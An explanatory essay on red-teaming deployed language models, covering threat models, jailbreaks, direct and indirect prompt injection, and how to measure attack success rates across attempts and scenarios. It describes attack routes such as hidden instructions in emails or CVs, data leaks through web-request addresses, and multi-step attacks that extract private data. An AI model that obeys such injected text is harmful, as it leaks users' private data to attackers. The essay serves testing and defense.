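# Testing the security of deployed language models release by release

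## What it means to test a deployed model against attackers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and build them into chatbots, coding tools and agents, which carry out tasks for a person by operating other software. All of these products attract attackers. Some are users who want help that the developer has set the model to refuse. Others are outsiders who want to reach someone's files or money through that person's assistant.

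Developers and security specialists test language model products by attacking them, ideally before anyone else does. This is usually called red teaming, which OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes as a structured search, by people or by AI, for the risks of a new system. Testers start over whenever a developer replaces a model or changes the product around it, because the new version may not resist the attacks that the old one did.

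### The model and the product around it

For example, an assistant that reads a person's email and sends replies is built around a model, whose behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The model by itself can only output text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it the contents of the inbox and carries out its requests to search, draft or send. The harness also supplies the system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the assistant. The product also has safeguards, perhaps a classifier that scans incoming mail for suspicious text and a rule that blocks any message to a new address until the user approves it.

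Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs, and warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions. A weakness in any of these parts can help an attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, describes a video-processing service that relied on an outdated component. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to reach the service's internal resources. More model training would not have removed this weakness. The service's engineers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

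The opposite mistake is to test the bare model and assume that the result also holds for the product. An attack that works on the model may fail against a product that filters its inputs, and the harm from a successful attack depends on what the product can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative-writing assistant with a tool that summarizes patient records, both of which could run on the same model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A security result therefore describes the specific combination of model, harness and safeguards that was tested.

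### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer or operator has set it to refuse. Suppose the operator of the email assistant has told it not to write verse about colleagues. If a user asks for a short story in which a character recites a limerick about the accounts department, and the assistant writes it, the request is a trivial jailbreak.

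In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from someone who has no authority to give them, as if they came from its user or operator. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the product. For example, an operator might require a company signature under every email, and a user might enter a fake notice from the operator withdrawing the requirement. The injection has worked if the model then leaves out the signature. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to approve it for interview.

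People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained. The two overlap. A user who impersonates the operator to get forbidden help is doing both, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of an injection. But the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an indirect injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot. An attacker who can publish a web page or send an email can attempt it without access to the product. Greshake and colleagues named email assistants as a target and noted that a malicious message could spread like a worm if the assistant that read it also sent it on.

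Models are open to this because the harness joins the system prompt, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, since they process instructions and data in the same way.

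Developers insert tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank those sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally represent text as coming from the source its tag indicates. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize which tag surrounded a passage. Then they gave several models text that was tagged as tool output but written like a user's message. The probes assigned the true source a probability of only 9 to 20 percent and classified the text mostly as the user's. Greater confusion also predicted more successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent at the lowest measured confusion to 70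 percent at the highest.

Security specialists disagree about how far prompt injection can be fixed. David C thinks it may never be fully mitigated, and advises builders to limit what a deceived assistant can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that builders must assume a model can output anything once it has read untrusted text. But they expect layered defenses to largely contain prompt injection, as they have buffer overflows, a kind of memory bug that plagued software in the early 2000s. That comparison seems too optimistic, because engineers can fight memory bugs by having the processor track what each piece of memory is for, and language models lack that kind of separation.

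### Why a security score depends on the opponent

A capability test measures how well a model does on given tasks. The tester collects, say, 500 programming problems, runs the model on them and reports the share it solves. The problems stay the same whatever the model does, and another tester with the same problems and setup should get a similar number. A security test is supposed to measure what happens on the worst input an attacker can find.

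*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) expresses the worst case mathematically. Let L(f(x), y) be the size of the error when model f receives input x and the right answer is y. Average performance is the mean of L over typical inputs, and a few hundred samples are often enough to estimate it. Worst-case performance is the mean, over the same inputs, of the *largest* L that an attacker can cause by replacing x with any permitted alternative x′. Testers can rarely search all the alternatives, so they use the worst one they find for each input, and the true worst-case performance can be worse than what they measure.

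Running more random tests does little to reveal rare failures that an attacker may find by looking for them. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure. A low attack success rate, meaning that few of the attacks worked, may therefore reflect either a strong product or a weak attacker.

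Ye and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of attack can affect the results. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025 on 313 harmful requests from a benchmark. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4 percent of the time. A new attack, which imitated the style of a source that the models treat as trusted, succeeded 17 to 52 percent of the time on the three GPT-5 models and more than 80 percent of the time on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for standard jailbreaks came from OpenAI's own documents, but the gap is probably too wide for differences in method to explain. Even the higher figures are not an upper limit, because Ye and colleagues sent each attack only once and did not refine it after a failure.

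A more capable model does not automatically score better on security. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones cannot, which gives attackers another way to disguise a request. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed instructions better, and the team suspects that this skill can make a model easier to jailbreak. Comparing security across companies is even harder. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standardized way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that each company tested its own systems with its own methods and without independent verification.

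Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as an improvement. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defense is no more robust than another if the only difference is that breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Bullwinkel and colleagues say practical security should aim to increase the resources an attack requires, ideally far beyond what the attacker would gain. These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a defense that adds a month of expert labor would deter most people even though one that adds nine seconds would deter nobody.

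### From image classifiers to pre-launch red teaming

Much of the thinking behind these tests comes from research on image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture can make a program mislabel it. In the late 2010s researchers published many defenses, most of which were soon broken; *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* alone reports attacks on seven. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published advice on how to test a defense. Its designers should first state a threat model, a written account of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. They should then attack the defense adaptively, which means tailoring the attack to it, on the assumption that a real attacker will know how it works. Carlini and colleagues considered non-adaptive tests "of very limited utility". They called robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and short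 of a proof, the only evidence for that is a serious attempt that fails.

Developers of generative AI took up a looser practice called red teaming, which began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity before it reached AI, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that testers of the DALL-E systems got sexual images past the existing defenses by describing things that merely look similar, and that OpenAI strengthened the defenses before deployment. For GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, experts spent 10 to 40 hours each over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023). OpenAI cautioned that this exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. The hacker conference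 DEF CON hosted a much larger public exercise that summer. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers in four phases from March to June, though they used the full iPhone app only in the last phase. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found it unclear what the term meant, and wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes the practice for focusing narrowly on technical flaws in models.

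### Why one test before launch is not enough

Ahmad and colleagues explain that early tests, on a model without safeguards, can reveal its underlying risks, but the findings may be obsolete once the developer finishes the product. Only the live product has every protection in place, including monitoring and enforcement against abusive accounts, but by then the public is already using it.

The product keeps changing after launch. The developer ships new weights, and the operator rewrites the system prompt or loosens a classifier that was blocking too much legitimate mail. Even a repair can introduce a new vulnerability, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair instead of a single round.

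Giving a model new tools can affect its security as much as changing its weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, identifies a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An email assistant that can read the inbox but not send anything has only the first two. A hidden instruction in a stranger's email might distort its summaries, but could not make it send the user's messages to an attacker. Once the operator adds a send function, the same instruction can make the same model send them. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who tested GPT-4, raised a similar worry in 2023. He told the Financial Times that the system was "frozen" for now and asked what would happen once it had access to the internet.

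Attackers change their methods too. Greshake and colleagues described attacks through email in early 2023, when such attacks were mostly research demonstrations. In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users. An assistant that has not changed since its launch now has to cope with such messages, and its old test results cover them only if the testers tried something similar.

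## Setting the scope: who attacks, through what, and what counts as success

Before they attack the email assistant, its testers have to decide which attacker to imitate. A stranger who can only send email, a subscriber who types into the chat box, and an employee with a login to the server could all do damage, and each calls for different tests. The testers record their choice in the threat model. Its format varies between organizations, but eight decisions affect the result most: the asset to protect, the attacker's goal, the surfaces the attacker controls, the attacker's knowledge, the attack budget, the configuration under test, the check for success, and the exclusions.

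### Eight decisions about the email assistant

An asset is anything someone would be sorry to lose. An attacker might steal the private messages of the assistant's user, or abuse the user's reputation by writing in their name. The operator pays for every token the model processes, so an attacker might also run up the bill. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang class these "denial-of-wallet" attacks as threats to a service's availability. Each asset needs its own tests. Suppose the team begins with the private messages.

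The attacker's goal has to be something the attacker either achieves or doesn't. "Compromise the mailbox" is too vague to test. The team might instead define the goal as getting the assistant to send the text of a confidential contract to an outside address.

Surfaces are the places where the attacker's text can reach the model. An outsider controls the subject, body and attachments of any email they send. A colleague's reply can quote that email, so the outsider's text can also arrive from a trusted address. The outsider cannot write in the chat box or the system prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this person an external-content adversary, distinct from a user who types prompts or someone who tampers with training data or with software the product depends on. They note that one attacker may combine several of these roles, for example by trying out a product as an ordinary user and then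 planting a web page for it to find.

A team can easily underestimate what the attacker knows, because an outsider can often find out which product the target uses, buy a subscription and study it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise designers to treat a system prompt as something attackers may recover, so the team should assume this attacker has read it. The attacker does not have the model's weights and cannot see the mailbox, but knows that the contract exists, perhaps because they bid for it and lost.

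The attack budget can limit the number of emails, hours of skilled work, computing power or money. For example, the attacker might be allowed ten emails per scenario and two days to work on them. The team should also record what the attacker learns from each failure, since an attacker who gets an automatic reply can use it to adjust the next email instead of guessing.

The configuration includes the model version, the system prompt, the tools and permissions, the safeguards, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Testers need to record these in detail. For example, the assistant needs the user's approval before it writes to a new address, and the operator could enforce that in two ways. Code in the harness could block the message whatever the model outputs, or the system prompt could tell the model to ask first. ChatGPT uses the prompt method, according to OpenAI's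 *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reports its tests of the model. OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in the system message and trains the model to follow it. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.99 out of 1 in a test of confirmations before high-stakes messages, but an injection that deceives the model might also get it to skip the question. Testers therefore need to record which method was used, not only that the approval rule was on.

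To check whether an attack succeeded, the team can plant a fake contract containing an invented phrase in each test mailbox and have a program search the attacker's inbox for the phrase. The program would miss a contract that the assistant had translated or summarized, so a person should also read a sample of the outgoing mail. If the assistant drafts the message and the approval rule stops it, the attack has failed but the model has still followed the injection, and the team should record both. The team should also record whether the assistant did the user's work, because an assistant that refused to open any email would pass every test.

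A failed attack is informative only if the model saw it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, describes browser tests that use only environments where the model is sure to see the malicious text. Checking whether a jailbreak worked takes more judgment than checking whether an attacker stole a phrase. OpenAI grades whether a reply would meaningfully help someone do harm, and two careful graders could disagree about that.

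Finally, the team writes down what the threat model excludes, in this case a stolen password, a break-in at the mail server and a dishonest employee of the operator. For each exclusion, the team should give a reason and name who covers it, since readers may otherwise assume that the product was tested for it and passed.

If all the attacks fail, the team can report that an outsider who knew the system prompt, but not the mailbox, sent ten emails per scenario and never obtained the contract from this version with both safeguards on. This result does not establish that the assistant is safe from prompt injection.

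### Changing one part at a time

Now the operator lets the assistant open web pages. Text from any page it visits can reach the model, so the team has to add scenarios with hostile pages. The new tool can also leak data, because a web request can carry text in its address to whoever runs the site. The approval rule for new email recipients does not prevent this. The old success check covers only the attacker's inbox and would miss the leak, so the team must monitor the attacker's web server too. The team must also rerun the email scenarios, because an email that failed before might now work by sending the model to a page. Tests of parts that the tool does not affect, such as whether the harness blocks unapproved recipients, remain valid.

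Other tools would require other additions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that an injection can persist in an assistant's stored memory. If the operator added stored memory, the team would need tests that run across several sessions, since an instruction planted in one session might not take effect until a later one.

A longer attack budget requires fewer new scenarios. If the team raises the limit from ten emails to 200, it can keep the successes it has already recorded and rerun only the scenarios in which the attacker failed. The extra attempts can raise the success rate considerably. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with 100. A report that stopped at one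 attempt would have made the same model look far more secure. A long campaign may also trigger defenses that ten emails would not, such as a spam filter that blocks the sender after the fiftieth message, and the team should add a test of that.

Testers can also switch the safeguards off. They then have to rerun every scenario in which a safeguard might have stopped the attack, and the new results apply to the model and harness alone. Anthropic ran its browser tests of Opus 5 without safeguards inside Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, even though Cowork never runs without them. OpenAI left its production safeguards out of the jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 and cautioned that these tests measure only one layer of its defenses. Such tests don't cover the product as sold, but they show how much its security depends on the safeguards, which matters if an attacker finds a way around them.

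The team should then test the safeguards against the attacks that fooled the model. In some products, Anthropic uses probes to inspect incoming tool results and a classifier that can block outgoing actions. It reasons that an attack has to defeat both independently. That is plausible, but the team should check it by running the same attack against both layers, because an email that disguises its instruction as routine business could get past the probes and also make the resulting action look routine.

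Comparisons between companies can mislead when their models are tested with different safeguards. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but ran its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included some. Any such safeguards would have helped the rivals, so they cannot explain the lead Anthropic reports for Opus 5.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI define the scope

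Microsoft's AI red team describes each attack in five terms, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology. The System is the model or application under test, and the Actor is the person the testers imitate. The tactics, techniques and procedures range from the broad stages of the attack to the exact steps needed to reproduce it. The Weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the Impact is the resulting harm.

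Their example is an email assistant that can only summarize. A scammer, the Actor, sends an email with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The Weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The Impact depends on what happens when the user clicks the link, which might steal data or install malware. The assistant can't send email, so a threat model that covered only stolen messages would have missed this attack.

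Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the Impact and working backward to the ways an attacker could cause it. Testers who start from a favorite technique are more likely to find something irrelevant to real risks. The Actor need not be hostile, since the team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The ontology has no separate entry for the attack budget or the exclusions, and testers can't fill in the Weakness until an attack has worked. It therefore seems better suited to recording findings than to stating in advance what a test will cover.

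When OpenAI works with outside experts, it sets the scope largely by choosing people and giving them access. Ahmad and colleagues suggest a question for each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they know the model's development and early results. The outside testers then refine or widen those priorities. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behavior. Misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3, so OpenAI needed testers with other backgrounds.

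Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: an unreleased model with no mitigations, one with some mitigations such as trained refusals, one with protections in both the model and the surrounding system, and the live product. They warn that a model at the earliest stage may be hard to use and may not show its full abilities. The interface also affects what testers can do. Testers using a programming interface can send the email assistant thousands of inputs automatically, but they might never see the approval button that its users click. Testers using the finished app would see the button but could try far fewer attacks.

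In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes the most severe harms as requiring an attacker to complete a chain of steps, and says it places barriers along the whole chain. The same reasoning applies to the stolen contract. The hostile email has to get past the scanner, the model has to read and follow it, the assistant has to find the contract, and the message has to go out despite the approval rule. A team can place its success check at any of these steps. An early check reveals more weaknesses, while a check at the end comes closer to measuring the harm.

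OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, places threat modeling under safeguards and has a separate page on biological and chemical threats. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists a further part on AI self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. OpenAI probably included it because GPT-6.2 Astra reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. In July, OpenAI had found that no GPT-5.6 model did. OpenAI also says, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that its internal precautions address misaligned behavior by the model as well as misuse by people, so the danger need not come from an attacker. But a scope built around catastrophes leaves little room for smaller harms, such as the theft of a contract. In the card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports its prompt injection tests in a separate section on robustness.

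### What the public taxonomies add

Teams can use three public references to check for anything they have forgotten. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their June 2026 survey against all three, and say the NIST and OWASP documents supply a working vocabulary and categories of mitigation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The 2025 edition (AI 100-2e2025) sorts attacks by when they occur in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. A team that has considered only stolen email could use that list to notice that an attacker might also want to overload the assistant or make it misstate a price.

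ATLAS, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, is more useful for describing how an attack unfolds. It groups techniques by the tactics they serve, such as gaining access to a model or evading its defenses, and gives each technique a code. Two teams that use different names for prompt injection can tell they found the same thing by its code, AML.T0051. Microsoft's team maps its attacks to ATLAS, and to MITRE's older catalog of conventional attacks, whenever it can.

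The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Its 2025 list puts prompt injection first and also includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. For the email assistant, the risk of excessive agency is a reason to ask whether it needs to send mail without approval, a design question that testers might never reach through attacks alone.

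A team can't learn from these references how many emails its attacker may send or whether the classifier should be on. Two products could both list "prompt injection: tested" beside the same code, one after a single attempt and the other after 10,000. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also warn against treating the categories as mutually exclusive, since a single attack can combine a poisoned document, disguised text and a tool with too many permissions.

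### Permissive or realistic attackers

Teams disagree most about how much help to give the simulated attacker. Anthropic calls the threat model for its adaptive tests of Opus 5 "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimizes directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, up to 200 in the coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they do not know the details of the target's setup and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly.

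OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A single chip would need about 80 years to do that much work, and few criminals have access to comparable computing power.

Those who favor realistic limits can point to how attackers behave. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as methods that calculate an optimal input from a model's internals. Those methods usually require access that commercial products do not give. They cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues on web pages that had evaded a phishing detector with simple tricks, such as cropping images and stretching logos. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritizing simple techniques and attacks on the whole system, since real adversaries are more likely to try them. A team that spends its limited hours perfecting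 an exotic attack has fewer left for flaws like the outdated video component.

Defending against an unusually powerful attacker can also burden everyone else. An email assistant that required approval for every reply would be very secure, but many people would stop using it. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can hinder legitimate users. It lets those users easily retry on a less capable model.

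The argument for permissive tests is that the attacker's disadvantages may not last. Anyone who subscribes to a popular assistant can set up a mailbox and practice on it, and no victim will see the failures. The developer might notice, but only if it monitors for such practice. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. An attack that works once in 200 tries could therefore compromise several assistants if thousands read the page. Attackers can also share what works, so a novice may need only a minute to copy a technique that took an expert weeks to find.

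Permissive tests also help compare releases, because a stronger attacker exposes differences that weaker attacks miss. Anthropic reports that its models have saturated most public prompt injection benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell one release from the next.

Permissive testing seems easier to justify for a product that anyone can buy, because the attacker can study the same software as the victim. Realistic limits are easier to defend for an assistant that one company has built for its own staff, with an unpublished system prompt and a security team that reads the logs. Even then, a permissive test is useful because it shows what could happen if the prompt leaked. Neither kind of test can give the chance of a real break-in, which also depends on how many people try and what they stand to gain.

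A test can be permissive in one respect and restrictive in another. Anthropic's coding tests allowed the attacking program a generous 200 attempts per scenario, and the program had already practiced on the same 40 scenarios. But it had practiced against earlier models rather than the new ones being tested, whereas a real attacker could practice on Opus 5 itself from the day of its release. Readers could easily overlook this limit if the test is described only as permissive.

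### How a narrow scope can make a product look safe

Testing only one surface can make a model look more secure than it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused illegal requests that testers typed, but often complied when they placed the malicious instructions on top of an image.

Testing with single messages can mislead in the same way. According to VentureBeat, the testing firm Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent in multi-turn conversations. Most chatbot users can send another message after a refusal, so a threat model that allows only one is hard to justify.

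A team that tests each part of a product separately may also miss an attack that crosses several parts. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A team checking only the model's replies might have classed the first step as a minor disclosure.

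Testing only known attacks is another narrow choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. As OpenAI acknowledges, those earlier models were bound to do worse on it. This somewhat biases the comparison in the new model's favor. OpenAI partly addressed the problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data. It also ran a test with attackers that change their approach during a conversation. If OpenAI had used only familiar prompts, nobody could have told whether Astra resisted jailbreaks in general or only the kind in its training data.

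Even when a test result is carefully scoped, people who repeat it may leave out its limits. The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rests on Anthropic's browser tests, in which attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. They had ten attempts at each, and Anthropic had its strongest safeguards switched on. Attackers also failed in every scenario against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the same safeguards, but they broke 71 of the 129 without them. The safeguards may therefore account for most of Opus 5's result, and a company that built its own browser agent with Opus 5 would not automatically get them.

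## Measuring resistance: rates, attempts and uncertainty

Suppose the email assistant's testers write 20 scenarios and send ten hostile emails in each. Six of the 200 emails work, three in one scenario and three in another. The team could accurately report that 3 percent of the emails worked or that the attacker broke 10 percent of the scenarios. A reader who sees only "attack success rate" cannot tell which rate the team reported.

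### Attempts, scenarios and success within k tries

The success rate per attempt is the number of attempts that worked divided by the number made. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for jailbreaks, uses this definition. For N attack prompts x₁ to x_N that try to elicit a behavior y from a model f,

success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the classifier c returns 1 if the model's reply shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The formula assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Most products pick each token partly at random, so an attack can work once and fail the next time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed successful attacks against the models they had originally fooled, and many of them failed.

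The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. It can only rise as the attacker keeps trying, so it means little without the number of attempts. Success within k attempts includes that number. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts on a scenario works, averaged over the scenarios. In the email example it is 3 percent for k = 1 and 10 percent for k = 10. The team can also work out the values in between, provided it wrote all the emails in advance and their order does not matter. If c of the n attempts on a scenario worked, the chance that k attempts picked at random include a success is

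1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 2, this gives 53 percent in each of the two broken scenarios and an average of 5.3 percent over all 20.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on its probes in the coding tests of Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Each percentage represents fewer than 40 successes in 8,000 attempts, so the rise may well be due to chance.

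Testers also need a rule for what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which participants could try an attack in a chat before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The contest produced 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2 percent of chats or 12.8 percent of submissions. They used chats as the denominator, which seems right, since an attacker's failed drafts are attempts too. Only 0.5 percent of chats attacking Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

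The right measure depends on the attacker. A scammer who sends one email to each of a million people cares about the success rate per attempt. A rival who wants one company's contract can keep trying, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. But a large k can hide differences between models. On the benchmark in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a single query elicited 20 to 60 percent of the target behaviors, depending on the model. Ten queries elicited nearly all of them from most models, so at 100 queries, models of quite different strength would have looked the same.

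### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

Success rates cannot be compared fairly when they allow different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for one jailbreak method and 31 percent for another. The first method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while the second generated only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 98 percent of cases.

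Chouldechova and colleagues then tried no jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, which had reported that 31 percent succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat on a single try. They sent each request 50 times at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88 percent with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different judges, but repetition may account for much of the apparent success of sophisticated jailbreaks.

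The formula is less reliable for predicting one measured rate from another. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports results for one attempt and for 15 attempts on an indirect prompt injection benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a contest. The table compares these figures with the formula's predictions. The ranges in brackets allow for rounding in the one-attempt figure.

| Model | Reported, 1 attempt | Formula, 15 attempts | Reported, 15 attempts |
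|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% (2.2–3.7%) | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% (6.5–7.9%) | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% (37–38%) | 20.0% |

Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, but not the gaps for Opus 4.8 and Sol. More likely, the successful attacks are concentrated in a few vulnerable cases. Suppose that attacks succeed 5 percent of the time in 4 percent of cases and never in the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2 percent of the time on average. Fifteen attempts on a vulnerable case succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^15, or 54 percent, which gives 2.1 percent across all cases, close to the result for Opus 5. For Sol, a success rate of 14 percent in 22 percent of cases would give 3.1 percent for one attempt and 19.7 percent for 15. Other combinations of rates would also fit.

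If the attempts on each case are independent and equally likely to work, applying 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average p gives the highest possible value for the expected share of cases broken within k attempts. That share is lower when p varies between cases, because the curve flattens as p rises. Extra attempts add little on a case that is already weak and nothing on one that is invulnerable.

An average success rate does not show engineers which scenarios are weak. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards succeeded in 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. Every success came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was about 7.5 percent. If all the scenarios had been equally weak, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about nine of them.

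The gap between the formula's estimates and the reported rates widens with more attempts. For Opus 4.5, applying the formula to the one-attempt rate of 4.7 percent gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100, but The Decoder reports rates of 33.6 and 63 percent.

Neither the Opus 5 card nor Anthropic's earlier card for Sonnet 5 explains how the benchmark draws its 15 attempts. If each attempt uses a different attack, the gap suggests that some scenarios are much weaker than others. If the benchmark repeats one attack 15 times, the gap could arise because a few attacks are good and most are useless. In that case, an attacker who varied the text would succeed more often than the reported figures suggest.

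An attacker who learns from failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker revised its attacks on agents that use customer-management software. Its success rate rose from about 37 percent at the first iteration to more than 85 percent within three. Three independent tries at 37 percent each would have given 75 percent. Testers who want to know the success rate at k = 100 should therefore measure it instead of calculating it from k = 1.

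### What zero successes can prove

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, attackers broke none of the 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5. The true rate could still be above zero. If attackers can break a share r of all such scenarios, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all hold is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

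For n = 129, the bound is about 2.3 percent, or one scenario in 44. To get the bound below 0.1 percent, a team would need about 3,000 scenarios with no failures.

Anthropic's attackers made ten attempts per scenario, and ten attempts on the same web page are not independent. If the page's design happens to make an attack difficult, all ten will probably fail for the same reason. Putting all 1,290 attempts into the formula would therefore give an unjustified figure of 0.23 percent.

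Even the 2.3 percent figure holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, and they are not. Anthropic selected high-quality attacks, so the test was probably harder than a random sample of today's hostile web pages would be. But attackers will write new pages, some aimed specifically at Opus 5, and we can't calculate an upper limit on how often those will work from the 129 old scenarios.

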